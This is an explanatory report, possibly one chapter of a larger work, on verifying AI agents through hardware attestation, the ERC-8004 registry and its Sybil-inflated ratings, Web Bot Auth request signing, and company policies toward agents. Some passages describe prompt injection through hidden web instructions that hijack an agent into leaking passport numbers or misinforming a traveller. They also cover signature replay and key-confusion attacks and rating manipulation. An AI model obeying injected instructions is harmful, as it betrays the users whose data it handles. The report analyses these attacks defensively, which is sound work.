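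The woman's phone couldn't use this test on the airline's agent in any case. The test needs the model's weights, which many companies keep secret. It also works poorly when someone else has added a system prompt, and nearly every agent has one that outsiders can't see. One service that openly added its own prompt was flagged in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones. The contractor writes the agent's prompt, so it is better placed to use the test and could audit the company that rents it an open-weight model.

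### From a verified model to its behaviour

Suppose the hardware works perfectly and the phone has proof that the airline's agent runs a particular model on unmodified software. The proof doesn't establish what the agent will do next, but the woman might expect the agent to treat her passport number as that model usually treats personal data. The proof is useful because some models follow instructions more reliably or resist manipulation better than others.

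The operator's instructions can change what a model does. An agent might check a passport number against the entry rules and delete it under one system prompt, but store the number and offer her insurance under another. Both agents have the same weights and therefore the same model hash. If the attestation leaves out the prompt, as Jin and colleagues' does to protect the developer's secrets, the phone can't distinguish them.

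Outputs also vary even when the instructions stay the same. Most services choose words partly at random, and removing the randomness doesn't make their answers identical. Cai and colleagues sent 100 questions to several providers of Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, with the models set to choose the most likely word each time. The providers' outputs never exactly matched those from the team's own copies of the models, probably because of differences in hardware and serving software. Small differences in wording may be harmless in a chat, but they may lead an agent to call a different tool.

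Prompt injection through text that the agent reads during a task is a more serious problem. If the website where the agent looks up entry rules contains a hidden instruction, the agent may start sending passport numbers to an attacker. Signed nonces, workload attestation and hardware attestation don't reveal this. The workload still has the right identity and the hardware still reports the expected measurement, because the attacker hasn't altered anything that the checks cover.

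Otsuka and colleagues call this puppeteering. Secure hardware guarantees that the loaded code is running, and that guarantee still holds when the agent has been hijacked. The agent may even be authorized to open the database it takes the passport numbers from. They argue from how the checks work and don't measure how often such attacks succeed. A low success rate would make the agent safer to use, but the identity checks would still give the same results when an attack succeeded.

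Attestation can reveal that software has been updated, since new software has a new measurement, but the measurement doesn't show whether the change matters. A routine security fix and a switch to a worse model both produce an unfamiliar hash. A verifier that accepted only approved hashes would reject the airline's agent after every fix until somebody approved the new version. Accepting any hash the operator published would avoid that delay, but the verifier would be relying on the operator's word again.

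### Applying test results to the right system

Attestation can connect an agent to earlier tests, even if it can't predict the agent's next action. A benchmark score is little use to the woman if the contractor might have replaced the tested model. Jin and colleagues cite work on "attestable audits", which give users proof that the model they are talking to has passed particular safety tests. The same link could improve an *AgentDID* credential, which contains scores but no hardware evidence that the tested agent is still the one running.

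The link is strongest when the attestation covers the whole configuration. An auditor could test the model, system prompt and tools together and sign a hash of the combination. The contractor could show the prompt to the auditor and keep it secret from everyone else. If the contractor then replaced the model on 2 October, the agent's measurement would no longer match the September credential, and the woman's phone could refuse to send anything.

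An agent that makes no mistakes in 1,000 independent test conversations could still have a true error rate as high as 0.3% at the usual 95% confidence level, or 30 out of 10,000 passengers. That estimate assumes that real conversations resemble the tests. An attacker looks for a case that the auditor didn't try, so a clean result on ordinary travel questions is poor evidence of how the agent would handle a web page with hidden instructions. Tests with hostile text would help, but only for the kinds of attack they include.

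A tested and attested program also does not control what happens to data outside it. Jin and colleagues assume that the developer can read both the user's messages and the agent's replies, because the developer usually relays them. A contractor relaying messages this way could copy the passport numbers before they reached the protected program.

Some designs check an agent's actions as well as its software. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) presents AEGIS, a system for agents on high-performance computers that attests whether an agent's observed actions stay within limits derived from its authorised job. For the airline, one such limit might forbid sending passport numbers to any address except the border authority's. That limit could stop the hijacked agent, whichever model it ran on, if it were applied before the message was sent. But Otsuka and colleagues point out that an agent can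 obey every such rule and still pursue the wrong aim. For example, a hijacked agent could wrongly tell the woman she didn't need a visa without breaking any rule about where it sends data.

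## The ERC-8004 public registry of agents

The woman with the Friday flight can't learn from tests or attestation how the airline's agent has treated other passengers. ERC-8004, a draft standard for agent registries on Ethereum and compatible blockchains, lets an agent's clients rate it in public. A blockchain is a shared ledger, so no single company can delete an agent's entry or its bad reviews. Anyone can register an agent without permission.

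The draft dates from August 2025, according to *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* (2026), and people have already used it heavily. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (2026) counted 386,665 registered identities and 527,270 feedback records on 26 blockchains on 3 August 2026. The number of identities is more than a thousand times the 310 valid agent cards that the March survey found on the open web. However, most of the registrations have little substance.

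### The three registries

The Identity Registry is a program on the blockchain that gives each agent a token, a unique record that belongs to one wallet. A wallet here is an account that its owner controls with a private key. The token has the same format, ERC-721, as the digital collectibles called NFTs, so its owner can sell it or give it away. The agent's identifier has four parts:

| Part | Example | Meaning |
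|---|---|---|
| Namespace | `eip155` | The family of Ethereum-compatible blockchains |
| Chain ID | `1` | The particular blockchain: 1 is Ethereum, 56 is BNB Smart Chain and 8453 is Base |
| Registry address | `0x8004A169…` | The Identity Registry program on that blockchain |
| Agent ID | `24107` | The agent's number, which the registry assigns in order of registration |

Registration takes up to four steps, in the order given by Cobo's *ERC-8004 On-Chain Identity Standard for AI Agents*, a guide from a company that sells wallets for agents:

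1. The owner's software calls the registry's `register()` function and pays a transaction fee. The registry creates a token with the next number and assigns it to the owner's wallet.
2. The owner writes a registration file and stores the file's address in the token. Some owners do this during step 1, and others never do it.
3. The owner can name a separate wallet for payments. That wallet has to sign its consent.
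4. The owner can publish a file on its own domain, at `/.well-known/agent-registration.json`, that lists the agent's number.

The fourth step lets others confirm that the operator controls the domain the agent advertises, as OneKey's *Everything You Need to Know About ERC-8004* (2026) explains. Without this step, the registry shows only that some wallet owns the token.

The registration file resembles an A2A card. It has a name, a description and a list of services, which may include the address of an A2A card, a Model Context Protocol server or a DID. The owner writes all of it, and nobody checks it. If the file is on an ordinary web server, the owner can rewrite it without leaving a trace on the blockchain. A critic in the *ERC-8004* thread on an Ethereum discussion forum objected that the standard registers service addresses rather than agents, since it never defines an agent.

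The Reputation Registry stores feedback on agents. Each record contains the reviewer's wallet, a number and up to two tags for what the number measures, such as `uptime`. It can also link to a file with details, including proof of payment. Reviewers can revoke a record, but it stays visible. The registry rejects feedback from the agent's owner and from accounts the owner has authorised to manage the token. An early draft of *ERC-8004* also required the agent's signed permission for each reviewer and limited scores to between 0 and 100. Without the permission rule, a cheated client can complain without the agent's consent, but people who have never used the agent can also leave feedback.

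The Validation Registry records independent checks of an agent's work. The owner names a validator and links to the inputs and outputs of a task, and the validator posts a verdict. The validator might rerun the task with its own money at stake, or rely on hardware attestation. Because the owner chooses the validator, a verifier would still have to decide which validators to trust.

This third registry doesn't appear to have launched. Base is one of the main blockchains involved, and its documentation, *ERC-8004 Agent Registry*, lists only the other two. A developer in the same *ERC-8004* forum thread has built software to connect a dispute system to the third registry. But *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) found no deployment on the three blockchains it studied, and still describes the registry as pending in a version revised after comments from the standard's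 proposers.

### Registrations without agents

Xiong and colleagues collected every registration and feedback record on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base up to 13 May 2026. Ethereum's registry had opened on 29 January and the other two a few days later. They also downloaded the registration files that the tokens pointed to.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registrations | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
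| No file address | 53% | 9% | 37% |
| Valid registration file | 29.4% | 83.4% | 26.9% |
| Valid file that declares a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Agents registered in batches | 48.3% | Under 0.1% | 7.8% |
| Agents held by the top 1% of wallets | 58.5% | 12.1% | 54.9% |

A file counted as valid if its `type` field contained the exact label that ERC-8004 prescribes. Including services in files with the wrong label raises the shares only to 3.5%, 5.2% and 15.9%. The paper's abstract says the 3%, 4% and 15% had a live service endpoint, but the analysis counts agents whose files declare a service, whether or not anything answers at the address. The share with a working service is therefore probably lower.

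Most agents on BNB Smart Chain have valid files, but many of the files are copies. One template, "AI-driven multi-chain trading agent with on-chain reputation", describes 49,187 agents, almost all of them on that blockchain. A verifier can't use these descriptions to tell the agents apart.

On Ethereum, 446 batch transactions created 15,607 agents, up to 182 at a time. Large holdings and batches can be innocent, since some platforms register agents for their customers. An account associated with one such platform, Nookplot, received 6,975 tokens on Base and transferred 6,909 of them to different wallets.

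Ownership on BNB Smart Chain looks much more even, but one person can control many wallets. An updated version of *Web3 x AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes two ways registrants inflate the numbers. They can register many agents from one wallet, or they can use many wallets to register one agent each, as people do to collect free tokens that projects give to every participating wallet. A limit on registrations per wallet would prevent only the first. The 49,187 trading agents might come from a few people with many wallets, or from customers of one platform who each created an agent with a click.

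*From Agent Identity to Agent Economy* (Mafrur and Khusumanegara, 2026) reached a similar conclusion from a narrower sample, the first 10,000 agents on Ethereum and their records up to 9 April. Ten wallets held 51.4% of the agents, and the largest held 779. Only 67 agents (0.67%) declared a service, well below the 3% in the larger study. The difference is probably due to timing. More than 13,000 agents registered on Ethereum the day the registry launched there, so the whole sample comes from that day, and later registrants seem to have been somewhat more serious. The 10,000 agents are also among Xiong's 32,343, so the two studies don't independently confirm each other.

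### Why the ratings can't serve as a trust signal

The registry has a function that returns an agent's average rating. If the woman's assistant uses it and gets 92, that number could be meaningless, because reviewers choose their own tags and scales. On Ethereum, some ratings tagged `review` appear to be out of 5 and others out of 100. On Base, figures tagged `revenues` average about 1,640, so a single one could give an agent with a few mediocre ratings a very high average.

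If the assistant includes only one tag, it avoids mixing ratings with revenue, but it can still mix the two scales used within `review`. Xiong and colleagues also compared agents that had registered on more than one blockchain. Among 159 agents with ratings on both BNB Smart Chain and Base, the correlation between their average scores was only 0.05. Nearly all of them scored between 90 and 100 on BNB Smart Chain, which leaves little variation to correlate and also means those scores wouldn't help anyone choose an agent.

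A single reviewer can also move an average to almost any value. If an agent has n ratings with mean m, one new rating v changes the mean to τ when

v = (n + 1)τ − nm

The most-rated agent in the data had 1,552 ratings with a mean of 99.9. One rating of about −155,000 would bring its mean down to zero, and the registry accepts values as low as −10³⁸. Limiting ratings to a maximum of 100 would stop that trick, but an attacker could still raise a mean by adding perfect scores. He would need

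k = n(τ − m) / (100 − τ), rounded up

Two perfect scores would raise the mean of an agent with four ratings from 85 to 90. The median agent in the study needed only one such score.

Reviewers don't have to show that they ever dealt with the agent. Between 98.7% and 100% of feedback records on each blockchain contained neither proof of payment nor a reference to a task. Honest clients may have left this evidence out, so Xiong and colleagues also looked for payments. Agents can pay each other through x402, a protocol for small web payments, which leave a particular kind of transfer on the blockchain. Only 6.2% of reviewers on Base had ever sent such a transfer to anyone. Some of the others could have used an agent for free or paid in another way. But 11,800 of the 28,592 rated agents on Base had no registration file address, so clients who found them in the registry had no published service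 to use.

Writing a feedback record costs only the transaction fee, which had a median of 5.5 cents on Ethereum, 0.42 cents on BNB Smart Chain and 0.27 cents on Base. One perfect score lifts the median agent above 90, so faking a good reputation has the same median cost.

So far, most agents have little business that could be stolen through fake ratings. Among agents on Base whose payments the researchers could trace, the median had received only 70 cents, though that is 259 times the cost of a fake rating. The researchers didn't test whether anyone had lost money by relying on a manipulated score. If agents start to handle larger sums, the incentive to manipulate scores will grow, while a fake rating will still cost a fraction of a cent.

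### Sybil reviewers

The ban on owners rating their own agents has an obvious loophole, because an owner can open a new wallet and write the review from there. Sybil identities are many identities that one party creates to look like many independent parties. Xiong and colleagues searched for them through the money that pays transaction fees:

1. They found the wallet that first sent each reviewer the blockchain's own currency.
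2. They traced these payments back from funder to funder until they reached a starting wallet.
3. They grouped the reviewers whose money came from the same starting wallet, including across blockchains, and flagged them as Sybil identities.
4. They deleted the flagged reviewers' feedback and recalculated every agent's score.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
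| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybil identities | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Feedback from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no feedback left | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

The last row uses the paper's detailed results; the abstract gives 15.5%, 72.3% and 89.4%. With either set of figures, most rated agents on two of the three blockchains had no reputation left after the flagged reviews were removed.

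Reviewers can have the same original funder without having the same owner. Two strangers may have bought their first coins from the same exchange, for example, so the method may flag some honest reviewers. But the behaviour of the largest groups is hard to explain innocently. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 reviewers with the same original funder wrote 21,863 records about just 312 agents, and 73% of those records gave a score of exactly 70. That group produced about three-quarters of all feedback on the blockchain.

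The method can also miss groups, because it doesn't count smart contracts (programs on the blockchain) as funders. When the team traced one such contract on Base by other means, they found a single operator behind 80 wallets. Each wallet had given ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the 80 never made another transaction.

Claimed proof of payment didn't identify honest reviews either. On Base, flagged reviewers wrote 92.6% of the records with a payment proof, the same share as among records without evidence. The registry doesn't check the proof, so a reviewer can enter anything.

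Ethereum's figure in the table is better, with 84% of rated agents keeping some feedback after the flagged reviews are removed. But those reviews went disproportionately to agents that clients might choose. Of the rated agents with a valid file and a declared service, 81% had received at least one flagged review. Where agents also had other feedback, the flagged reviews had raised the median agent's score by 15.9 points.

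Feedback that passes a Sybil filter may still come from very few people. In the sample that Mafrur and Khusumanegara studied, 628 of the 10,000 agents had any feedback, and one reviewer had written 645 of the 980 feedback records. They suggest that this could reflect early testing or a platform's own review process. Such a reviewer isn't a Sybil, because it doesn't pose as many reviewers. Only 18 of the 628 agents had feedback from more than one reviewer, so the public reputation of the other 97% was based on a single wallet's feedback.

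### The proposers' position and the recommended changes

Xiong and colleagues sent their main findings to the standard's proposers and revised the paper after hearing back, but they don't quote the reply. The proposers had already acknowledged in Ethereum's early draft of the standard that Sybil attacks can inflate the reputation of fake agents. They described the protocol's contribution as making feedback public in a common format, and expected others to build services that rate the reviewers. In the current version, anyone who requests an average of an agent's feedback has to list the reviewers to include.

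This reasonably answers the complaint that raw averages are misleading, because the proposers never recommended using them. But the woman's assistant then needs a list of trusted reviewers, just as it needed a list of trusted issuers for credentials. According to Xiong and colleagues, the layer of services meant to assess reviewers doesn't exist yet, although a project called Helixa already ignores the registry's average and calculates its own score for agents on Base. Even a good service would have no evidence of a transaction that nobody recorded.

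The paper recommends six changes:

| Weakness | Recommended change |
|---|---|
| Empty registrations look like working agents | Define one standard test of whether an agent is live, and hide agents that fail it |
| Ratings use different scales | Fix a unit and range for each tag, with one standard tag for an overall rating |
| One record can move the average | Use a median or trimmed mean, and limit each reviewer's influence |
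| Reviewers may never have used the agent | Require a reference to a completed payment or an attested task |
| Fake feedback is almost free | Take a deposit that dishonest reviewers lose, or give more weight to larger payments |
| One party can pose as many reviewers | Group reviewers by funder or attested identity, and cap each group's influence |

Xiong and colleagues haven't tested these changes, and determined attackers could get around several of them. A median resists one extreme value, but rated agents on Ethereum have only two records on average, so three fake ones would form a majority. An operator could satisfy a payment requirement by paying its own agent from a second wallet, losing only the fees. Deposits deter fraud only if somebody investigates disputes. Attested identities would probably work best against Sybil reviewers, but they require an issuer that knows who the reviewers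 are, and ERC-8004's designers wanted a registry that anyone could use without approval.

### When a well-rated agent changes hands

Suppose a small company registers a visa-checking agent in March and receives token number 24107. By October, 200 travellers have given the agent genuine ratings, averaging 96 out of 100. The company then sells the token to a buyer who wants to collect passport numbers.

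| Part of the record | After the sale |
|---|---|
| Identifier | Unchanged |
| The 200 ratings and their average of 96 | Unchanged |
| Registration file | Unchanged until the buyer edits or replaces it |
| Payment wallet | Cleared, so the buyer has to set a new one |
| Owner's wallet | The buyer's |
| Operator, model and instructions | Whatever the buyer chooses, with no entry in the registry |

The buyer keeps the name and description but changes the service address to his own server. If the woman's assistant looks up agent 24107 on Wednesday, it finds an agent that 200 travellers recommended. The ratings are all authentic, but they describe the work of a company that no longer runs the agent.

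A token sale leaves a public record, unlike a sale of a DID's keys. The assistant could look for a change of owner and ignore ratings from before it. But it would also discard the history of agents that had only moved between two wallets of the same company, or from a platform to the customer who was already running them. Mafrur and Khusumanegara caution that a transfer shows little beyond a change of ownership or custody, since a person, a script or a marketplace could have started it.

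A dishonest seller can keep a sale off the public record by handing over the wallet's private key instead of transferring the token. Some platforms keep many tokens in one shared contract. If such a platform gave a customer's agent to someone else, the registered owner could stay the same.

The proposed extension *ERC-8217* (Makeig, 2026) describes a way to bind an agent's identity to another token, account or contract, which then controls it. An identity bound to a "master" NFT would move with it when the NFT changed owner. This is convenient for someone who buys the NFT and expects the agent to come with it, but a verifier would have to check the master NFT's sales history as well as the agent's.

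*Agent-to-Agent Finance* (Gong, 2026) treats how an agent's identity should bind its operator, model, wallet, service addresses and legal principal as an open research question. ERC-8004 reliably records only which wallet owns the token. A registry that also recorded the operator could start a new rating history whenever the operator changed, much as ERC-8004 already clears the payment wallet, but someone would have to report the change, as with credentials.

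None of the six recommended changes deals with sales of agents, and some could make them more common. A fake reputation now costs a fraction of a cent, so nobody has much reason to buy a real one. If filters removed the fake reviews, an agent with 200 genuine ratings would become valuable to buyers who couldn't earn those ratings themselves.

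## Signed requests from agents to websites

So far, the woman with the Friday flight has been checking the airline's agent. When her own assistant visits the airline's website, perhaps to look up the entry rules or check her in, the airline wants to verify whose software is sending the requests. Most agents identify themselves with a line of text that anyone can copy. Web Bot Auth, a protocol under development at the IETF, lets the assistant's operator sign each request instead.

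### The user-agent string

When software requests a web page, it sends lines of text called headers, including one, `User-Agent`, that identifies the software. A browser gives its name and version there, and the OpenAI agent that fetches pages for ChatGPT users includes `ChatGPT-User/1.0`. The website can't check this header from the request alone, so a scraper (a program that copies a site's content in bulk) can impersonate ChatGPT with one line of code.

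Even an honest agent can't always identify itself in the User-Agent string. An agent that works through an ordinary browser such as Chromium may have to keep the browser's own string so that pages display properly.

Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, find problems with the other ways websites can recognise an agent. An operator can publish the IP addresses its agent connects from, but many operators rent these from a cloud platform, so it may be unclear whose agent is using one. Buying dedicated addresses is expensive. An operator could also agree a password with each website, which works for a few partners but not for the whole web.

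*The AI Agent Identity Crisis* reports a test in which DataDome sent requests with a fake ChatGPT-User user-agent string to 698,214 websites and recorded whether each site allowed, challenged or blocked them. Of these sites, 79.7% let the request through and 17.8% stopped it. The sites could have detected the fake by checking the sender's IP address against those OpenAI publishes for ChatGPT-User.

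DataDome's test shows that a fake ChatGPT can read a page on most websites. It doesn't show that the name helped it get in, because the article describes no control, such as the same request with an ordinary browser's user-agent string. Nor does it establish DataDome's conclusion that nearly 80% of websites can't tell a real AI agent from an impostor. A bakery that shows its opening hours to every visitor would count among the 79.7%, although it has no reason to check anyone's identity, and some of the 17.8% may block every AI agent, including the real ChatGPT. DataDome sells bot detection, so it has a commercial interest in an alarming figure.

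Attackers can still benefit from copying an agent's name, because some security systems apply looser limits to well-known AI agents. DataDome describes one site where a surge of apparent ChatGPT traffic turned out to come from scrapers making 22 requests a second.

### Signing a request, step by step

Meunier (2025) of Cloudflare presented the first drafts of Web Bot Auth to the IETF's HTTP group in May 2025. The current version, which he wrote with Major of Google, became a working group document in September 2026. It is still a draft, but the group intends it to become a standard. Web Bot Auth builds on HTTP Message Signatures, a 2024 standard for signing chosen parts of a web request.

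Suppose the company behind the woman's assistant owns the domain assistant.example. A signed request then works like this:

1. The company creates a key pair and publishes the public key in a key directory, a file at `/.well-known/http-message-signatures-directory` on its domain.
2. When the assistant requests a page, its software adds a header that names assistant.example as the signer.
3. The software signs a short text containing the name of the website, the name of the signer and an expiry time.
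4. The airline's server reads the signer's name and fetches the key directory over an encrypted connection, unless it already has a recent copy.
5. The server picks out the right key, checks the signature and the expiry time, and decides what to do with the request.

The request might look like this. In a real one, the signer's address would begin with https and `Signature-Input` would be on one line.

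```
GET /entry-rules HTTP/1.1
Host: airline.example
User-Agent: Mozilla/5.0 ExampleAssistant
Signature-Agent: sig="assistant.example"
Signature-Input: sig=("@authority" "signature-agent";key="sig");
                 created=1796212800;
                 expires=1796213100;
                 keyid="NFcWBst6…";
                 tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: sig=:gHzpLNeH…:
```

| Part of the request | Meaning |
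|---|---|
| `GET /entry-rules` | The page that the assistant wants |
| `Host` | The website, which the signature covers under the name `@authority` |
| `User-Agent` | The old self-description, which this signature doesn't cover |
| `Signature-Agent` | The signer's address, where the airline can find the key directory |
| `sig` | A label that connects the three signature headers |
| `("@authority" "signature-agent";key="sig")` | The list of parts that the signature covers |
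| `created`, `expires` | Noon UTC on Wednesday 2 December 2026 and five minutes later, in seconds since the start of 1970 |
| `keyid` | A hash of the public key, so that the airline can find it in the directory |
| `tag` | The purpose of the signature |
| `Signature` | The signature itself |

A scraper that copies the `Signature-Agent` line can't produce a matching signature, because it doesn't have the private key. It also can't reuse this request's signature at another website, because the signed text names airline.example.

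It could, however, reuse the signature at airline.example. The signed text doesn't include the page address, so anyone who obtained a copy of the request could attach its signature to a request for any other page on the site until the signature expired. Meunier and Major recommend an expiry time of no more than 24 hours, which could still give an attacker a full day. They also advise operators to sign the page address and the type of request (such as reading a page or submitting a form), but an operator that omits both still complies with the draft. To protect a form's contents, the operator also has to add and sign a hash of them.

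A nonce would let the airline detect a second use of a signature. The Meunier and Major draft from June advised agents to include one in every signature. The September version dropped that advice and defers to the older signature standard, but a website can still refuse a request and ask for a new signature with a nonce. To reject repeats, a site must store each nonce until the signature expires and share the stored nonces among all its servers.

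The airline also has to store each key with the address where it found it. Suppose a scammer publishes his own key at scammer.example and sends the airline a signed request that correctly names scammer.example as the signer. He then signs a second request with the same key but names assistant.example as the signer. If the airline's software looks up stored keys by `keyid` alone, it finds the scammer's key, accepts the signature and attributes the request to assistant.example. The company behind the assistant couldn't detect or stop this, because the airline would never fetch the company's key directory.

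The protocol has no way to revoke a stolen key, so the operator can only remove it from the directory and wait for websites to fetch the updated version. The draft's sample directory lets websites keep a copy for a day, so a thief could go on signing valid requests for that long. Websites also keep using their stored copy if the directory is temporarily unreachable, because otherwise an operator's server failure would disable its agent everywhere.

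### What a valid signature proves

If the check succeeds, the airline knows that someone holding the private key for a public key published at assistant.example signed the text within the last five minutes. This is better evidence than a published agent card, which anyone can copy at any time. But Meunier and Major state that a valid signature doesn't show who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether anyone authorised the request.

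Biometric Update says Web Bot Auth verifies an agent's provider. This is accurate if the airline already knows which company owns assistant.example, but a scammer can register assistant-official.example, publish a key there and sign every request correctly.

The airline also can't tell which user sent the assistant, because an operator would normally sign for all its users with the same few keys. The protocol's June draft prohibited keys tied to a particular person. The September version drops the ban but warns that such keys expose personal information and make people easier to track. With shared keys, the signature doesn't show whether the woman, her husband, or a thief with her phone sent the assistant. Showing that she approved a particular action requires a different credential that names her and what she allowed.

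Some requests carry two signatures. In an example from the September draft, Alice's agent uses a browser that another company runs on its own servers. The agent signs the request, and the browser company then signs both the request and the agent's signature. The signatures show that the browser forwarded a request carrying the agent's signature, but not that the agent authorised the browser to act for it.

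A website also can't tell from a signature what the agent will do next. DataDome reports that attackers have used ChatGPT's infrastructure for SQL injection, an attack that enters database commands into a website's input fields. A signature on such a request would be valid because the request came from ChatGPT. DataDome warns websites not to give an agent unrestricted access just because they have verified its identity.

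### A card and a registry for signers

A key directory contains only keys, so a website that finds a problem with an agent doesn't learn from it whom to contact. Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier (2026), in *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth*, propose a Signature Agent Card for this purpose. Unlike an A2A agent card, it describes a visitor to websites. Among its fields are these:

| Field | Sample value | Meaning |
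|---|---|---|
| `client_name` | Example Bot | The agent's name |
| `contacts` | An email address | Where a website can complain |
| `trigger` | `fetcher` | A user's request sets off the visit; `crawler` would mean that the agent scans sites on its own |
| `purpose` | `search` | What the operator does with the data |
| `rfc9309-compliance` | `false` | Whether the agent claims to obey robots.txt, the file in which a site tells crawlers what to avoid |
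| `rate-expectation` | 10 requests a second on average, 100 at most | How much traffic to expect |

The operator fills in its own card, and nearly every field is optional. The airline can check some claims against its own records, for instance by counting requests or looking for visits to pages that robots.txt disallows. It can't check `purpose`, because it doesn't see what happens to the data afterwards. The `trigger` field describes the agent in general, so the value `fetcher` doesn't prove that a user asked for this particular visit.

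The proposed registry is a plain list of links to cards and key directories. Anyone can publish one on a file server or in a public code repository, and its owner can restrict access. The website still fetches the keys from the signer's own address, so a registry link helps the site find an agent but adds no proof of who runs it. Three people at Cloudflare and Amazon wrote the October version of this proposal, and no IETF group has adopted it.

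### Adoption by late 2026

Good figures on adoption are scarce. Meunier and Major list 11 client programs and three server programs that implement the protocol. Six of the 14 are in Cloudflare's code repository, and most of the rest are libraries, plug-ins and sample scripts. The list includes no well-known consumer assistant, but it covers only public code, and a company could sign requests without publishing its software. Some operators evidently use the protocol, since live systems still send an older form of the `Signature-Agent` header, according to the draft.

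Companies that sell bot detection have begun to check the signatures. Seon, a fraud-prevention company, checks them for agents that support the protocol, according to Biometric Update. Its product recognises 17 named agents and can also detect some that don't declare themselves. DataDome also checks signatures, but it reports that 80% of AI agents don't identify themselves by any reliable method, whether signatures or published IP addresses. The article doesn't explain how DataDome counted the agents, and this figure is separate from the 80% of websites in its spoofing test.

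Most web requests still carry no signature, so a website can't treat a missing one as a sign of bad intent. Meunier and Major advise sites to distinguish three results: verified, invalid, and unverified, which covers cases such as an unreachable directory. A site should run its existing bot checks on unverified requests.

### What Amazon, United and Delta do with agents

Three disputes and policies from autumn 2026 show how much depends on what a company does after it has identified an agent.

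Bishop (2026) reported on 20 September that Amazon had blocked Muse, a personal agent Meta had launched 12 days earlier (*Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*). Amazon had first asked Meta to keep Muse off its site. According to Digital Trends' *Amazon just kicked Meta’s AI shopper out of the digital mall*, Amazon complained that Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing. Amazon also said that Muse appeared to capture and store customers' login details. Meta had said that Muse uses stored passwords without being able to see them and asks for confirmation before sensitive actions.

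A signature would have answered the complaint about identification, but Amazon probably still would have blocked Muse. TechCentral.ie's *Amazon blocks shoppers who use Meta’s latest AI agent* reports that Amazon doesn't allow any outside agent to shop in its store. Amazon showed Muse's users a warning without needing a signature, and a signature would have made the agent even easier to block. An operator that expects a refusal therefore has a reason not to sign. The Indian Express' *United Airlines moves to block AI agents from its platform* notes that Walmart has a partnership with Muse, so the incentive is different there.

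Amazon's legal position is less certain than its technical one. Digital Trends reports that a court ruling in an earlier dispute over the shopping agent in Perplexity's Comet browser weakened Amazon's case under federal anti-hacking law. Amazon could still argue that the agents breach its terms of use.

United Airlines announced on 11 November that it would block unauthorised personal AI agents from booking flights. The airline argued that sharing passwords with an agent can expose sensitive data and lead to unwanted purchases or lost air miles, according to CBS News' *United Airlines bans AI agents from booking flights on behalf of travelers*. It also said that a human must confirm at check-in that a bag contains no banned items. Colhoun explains in *United Airlines Blocks Unauthorized Third-Party AI Bookings* that the ban extends to travel agencies and browser extensions, and that United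 doesn't consider an agent authorised just because a customer gave it her password. United was willing in principle to authorise agents but had no agreements in place.

Security is one motive for turning agents away, and avoiding middlemen is another. "I don't want to create another middleman," United's chief executive, Scott Kirby, said the day before the announcement, according to Engadget's *United is restricting AI agents from booking flights*. An airline that wants to deal with its customers directly will turn away an agent even if it is well identified.

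Delta lets agents make bookings through a customer's logged-in account and holds the customer responsible for what the agents do, according to Biometric Update's *Indicio*. Its chief executive, Ed Bastian, said in an interview that Delta can identify agents when they arrive. Using a customer named Lisa as an example, he added, "We understand who Lisa is, not who Lisa's agent is" (Shaikh, *Ed Bastian Says Delta Will Take ‘Nuanced’ Approach to AI Agents*). Delta thus relies mainly on the customer's login. It could use a signature to identify which company's assistant was using Lisa's account, which would help if one assistant started making mistakes for many customers. Neither the login nor the signature would show that Lisa had asked for the booking.

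If the woman's Friday flight were with United, she could ask a chatbot to help her plan the trip, but she would have to check in herself. Bastian said Delta would let an agent do things like check a customer in when it knows the customer wants that.

These policies affect few transactions so far. Bastian called the volumes at Delta "quite modest". Engadget reports that AI agents ordered 500 meals and four rides through Uber in the week of Halloween, out of 320 million trips and deliveries, or about one in 635,000. At that level, companies lose little business by refusing agents, but some may reconsider if agents start to bring in a noticeable share of their customers.

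### Protection for websites and the gatekeeping objection

Signed requests let a website treat agents individually. If a scraper calling itself the woman's assistant downloads every fare on the airline's site, the airline can slow down the unsigned requests and keep serving the signed ones. Without signatures, it might block an IP address that thousands of innocent users share. The assistant's operator benefits too, because a scraper can no longer damage the operator's reputation by using the assistant's name.

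Signatures are much better for admitting known agents than for keeping out bad ones. An operator whose agent has been blocked can register a new domain, publish a new key and return under a new identity. Meunier and Major don't try to prevent this. A valid signature from an unfamiliar domain is therefore of little use to a cautious website, which has good reason to admit only agents from domains it already knows.

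Critics of such systems fear that a few large companies will end up deciding which agents websites accept. Most websites won't maintain their own list of agents. They can leave the checking to a network between them and their visitors, as many sites do with Cloudflare, and that network's default settings could then determine which agents reach all of them. Employees of Cloudflare, Google and Amazon wrote the two drafts. The June draft itself raised the problem of who controls entry to a public list of signers. According to Biometric Update, Indicio, which sells a decentralised alternative, also says that a company running a central list could see every booking an agent makes and charge for each check, and that an outage at the company could take the agent offline.

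People who run their own agents would be worst off. They can sign requests from an agent on a home computer, but websites wouldn't recognize their domains. They also give up more privacy than customers of a large provider, who may share a key with millions of others. A home user's key identifies one household at every site the agent visits.

Defenders can reply that Web Bot Auth requires nobody's permission, because anyone with a web address can publish a key and a website can check it without earlier contact with the signer. Older methods were harder on small operators, who couldn't afford dedicated IP addresses or negotiate a password with every site. Anyone can also publish a competing registry. Meunier and Major state that the protocol gives websites no grounds to treat unsigned requests differently.

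That last assurance is weak, because the same draft leaves each website free to treat unsigned requests however it likes. If most reputable agents signed, a site would lose very little by refusing the rest. But the events of 2026 suggest that signatures aren't the main barrier. Amazon shut out Meta, one of the largest companies in the world, and United had authorised nobody. An agent needs a commercial agreement to get into such a site, and a large provider can negotiate hundreds, while a person running an agent at home can't negotiate any.

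Websites could reduce the problem by giving unknown signers limited access at first. The airline might let any signed agent read its entry rules at ten requests a minute and raise the limit for those that behave well. The protocol suits this approach because a signer keeps its address, and so its record with the site, when it changes keys. An agent run from someone's home would still have to build a reputation at each website separately, because Web Bot Auth has no way for sites to share an agent's record.

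## Credentials that name the person or company an agent acts for

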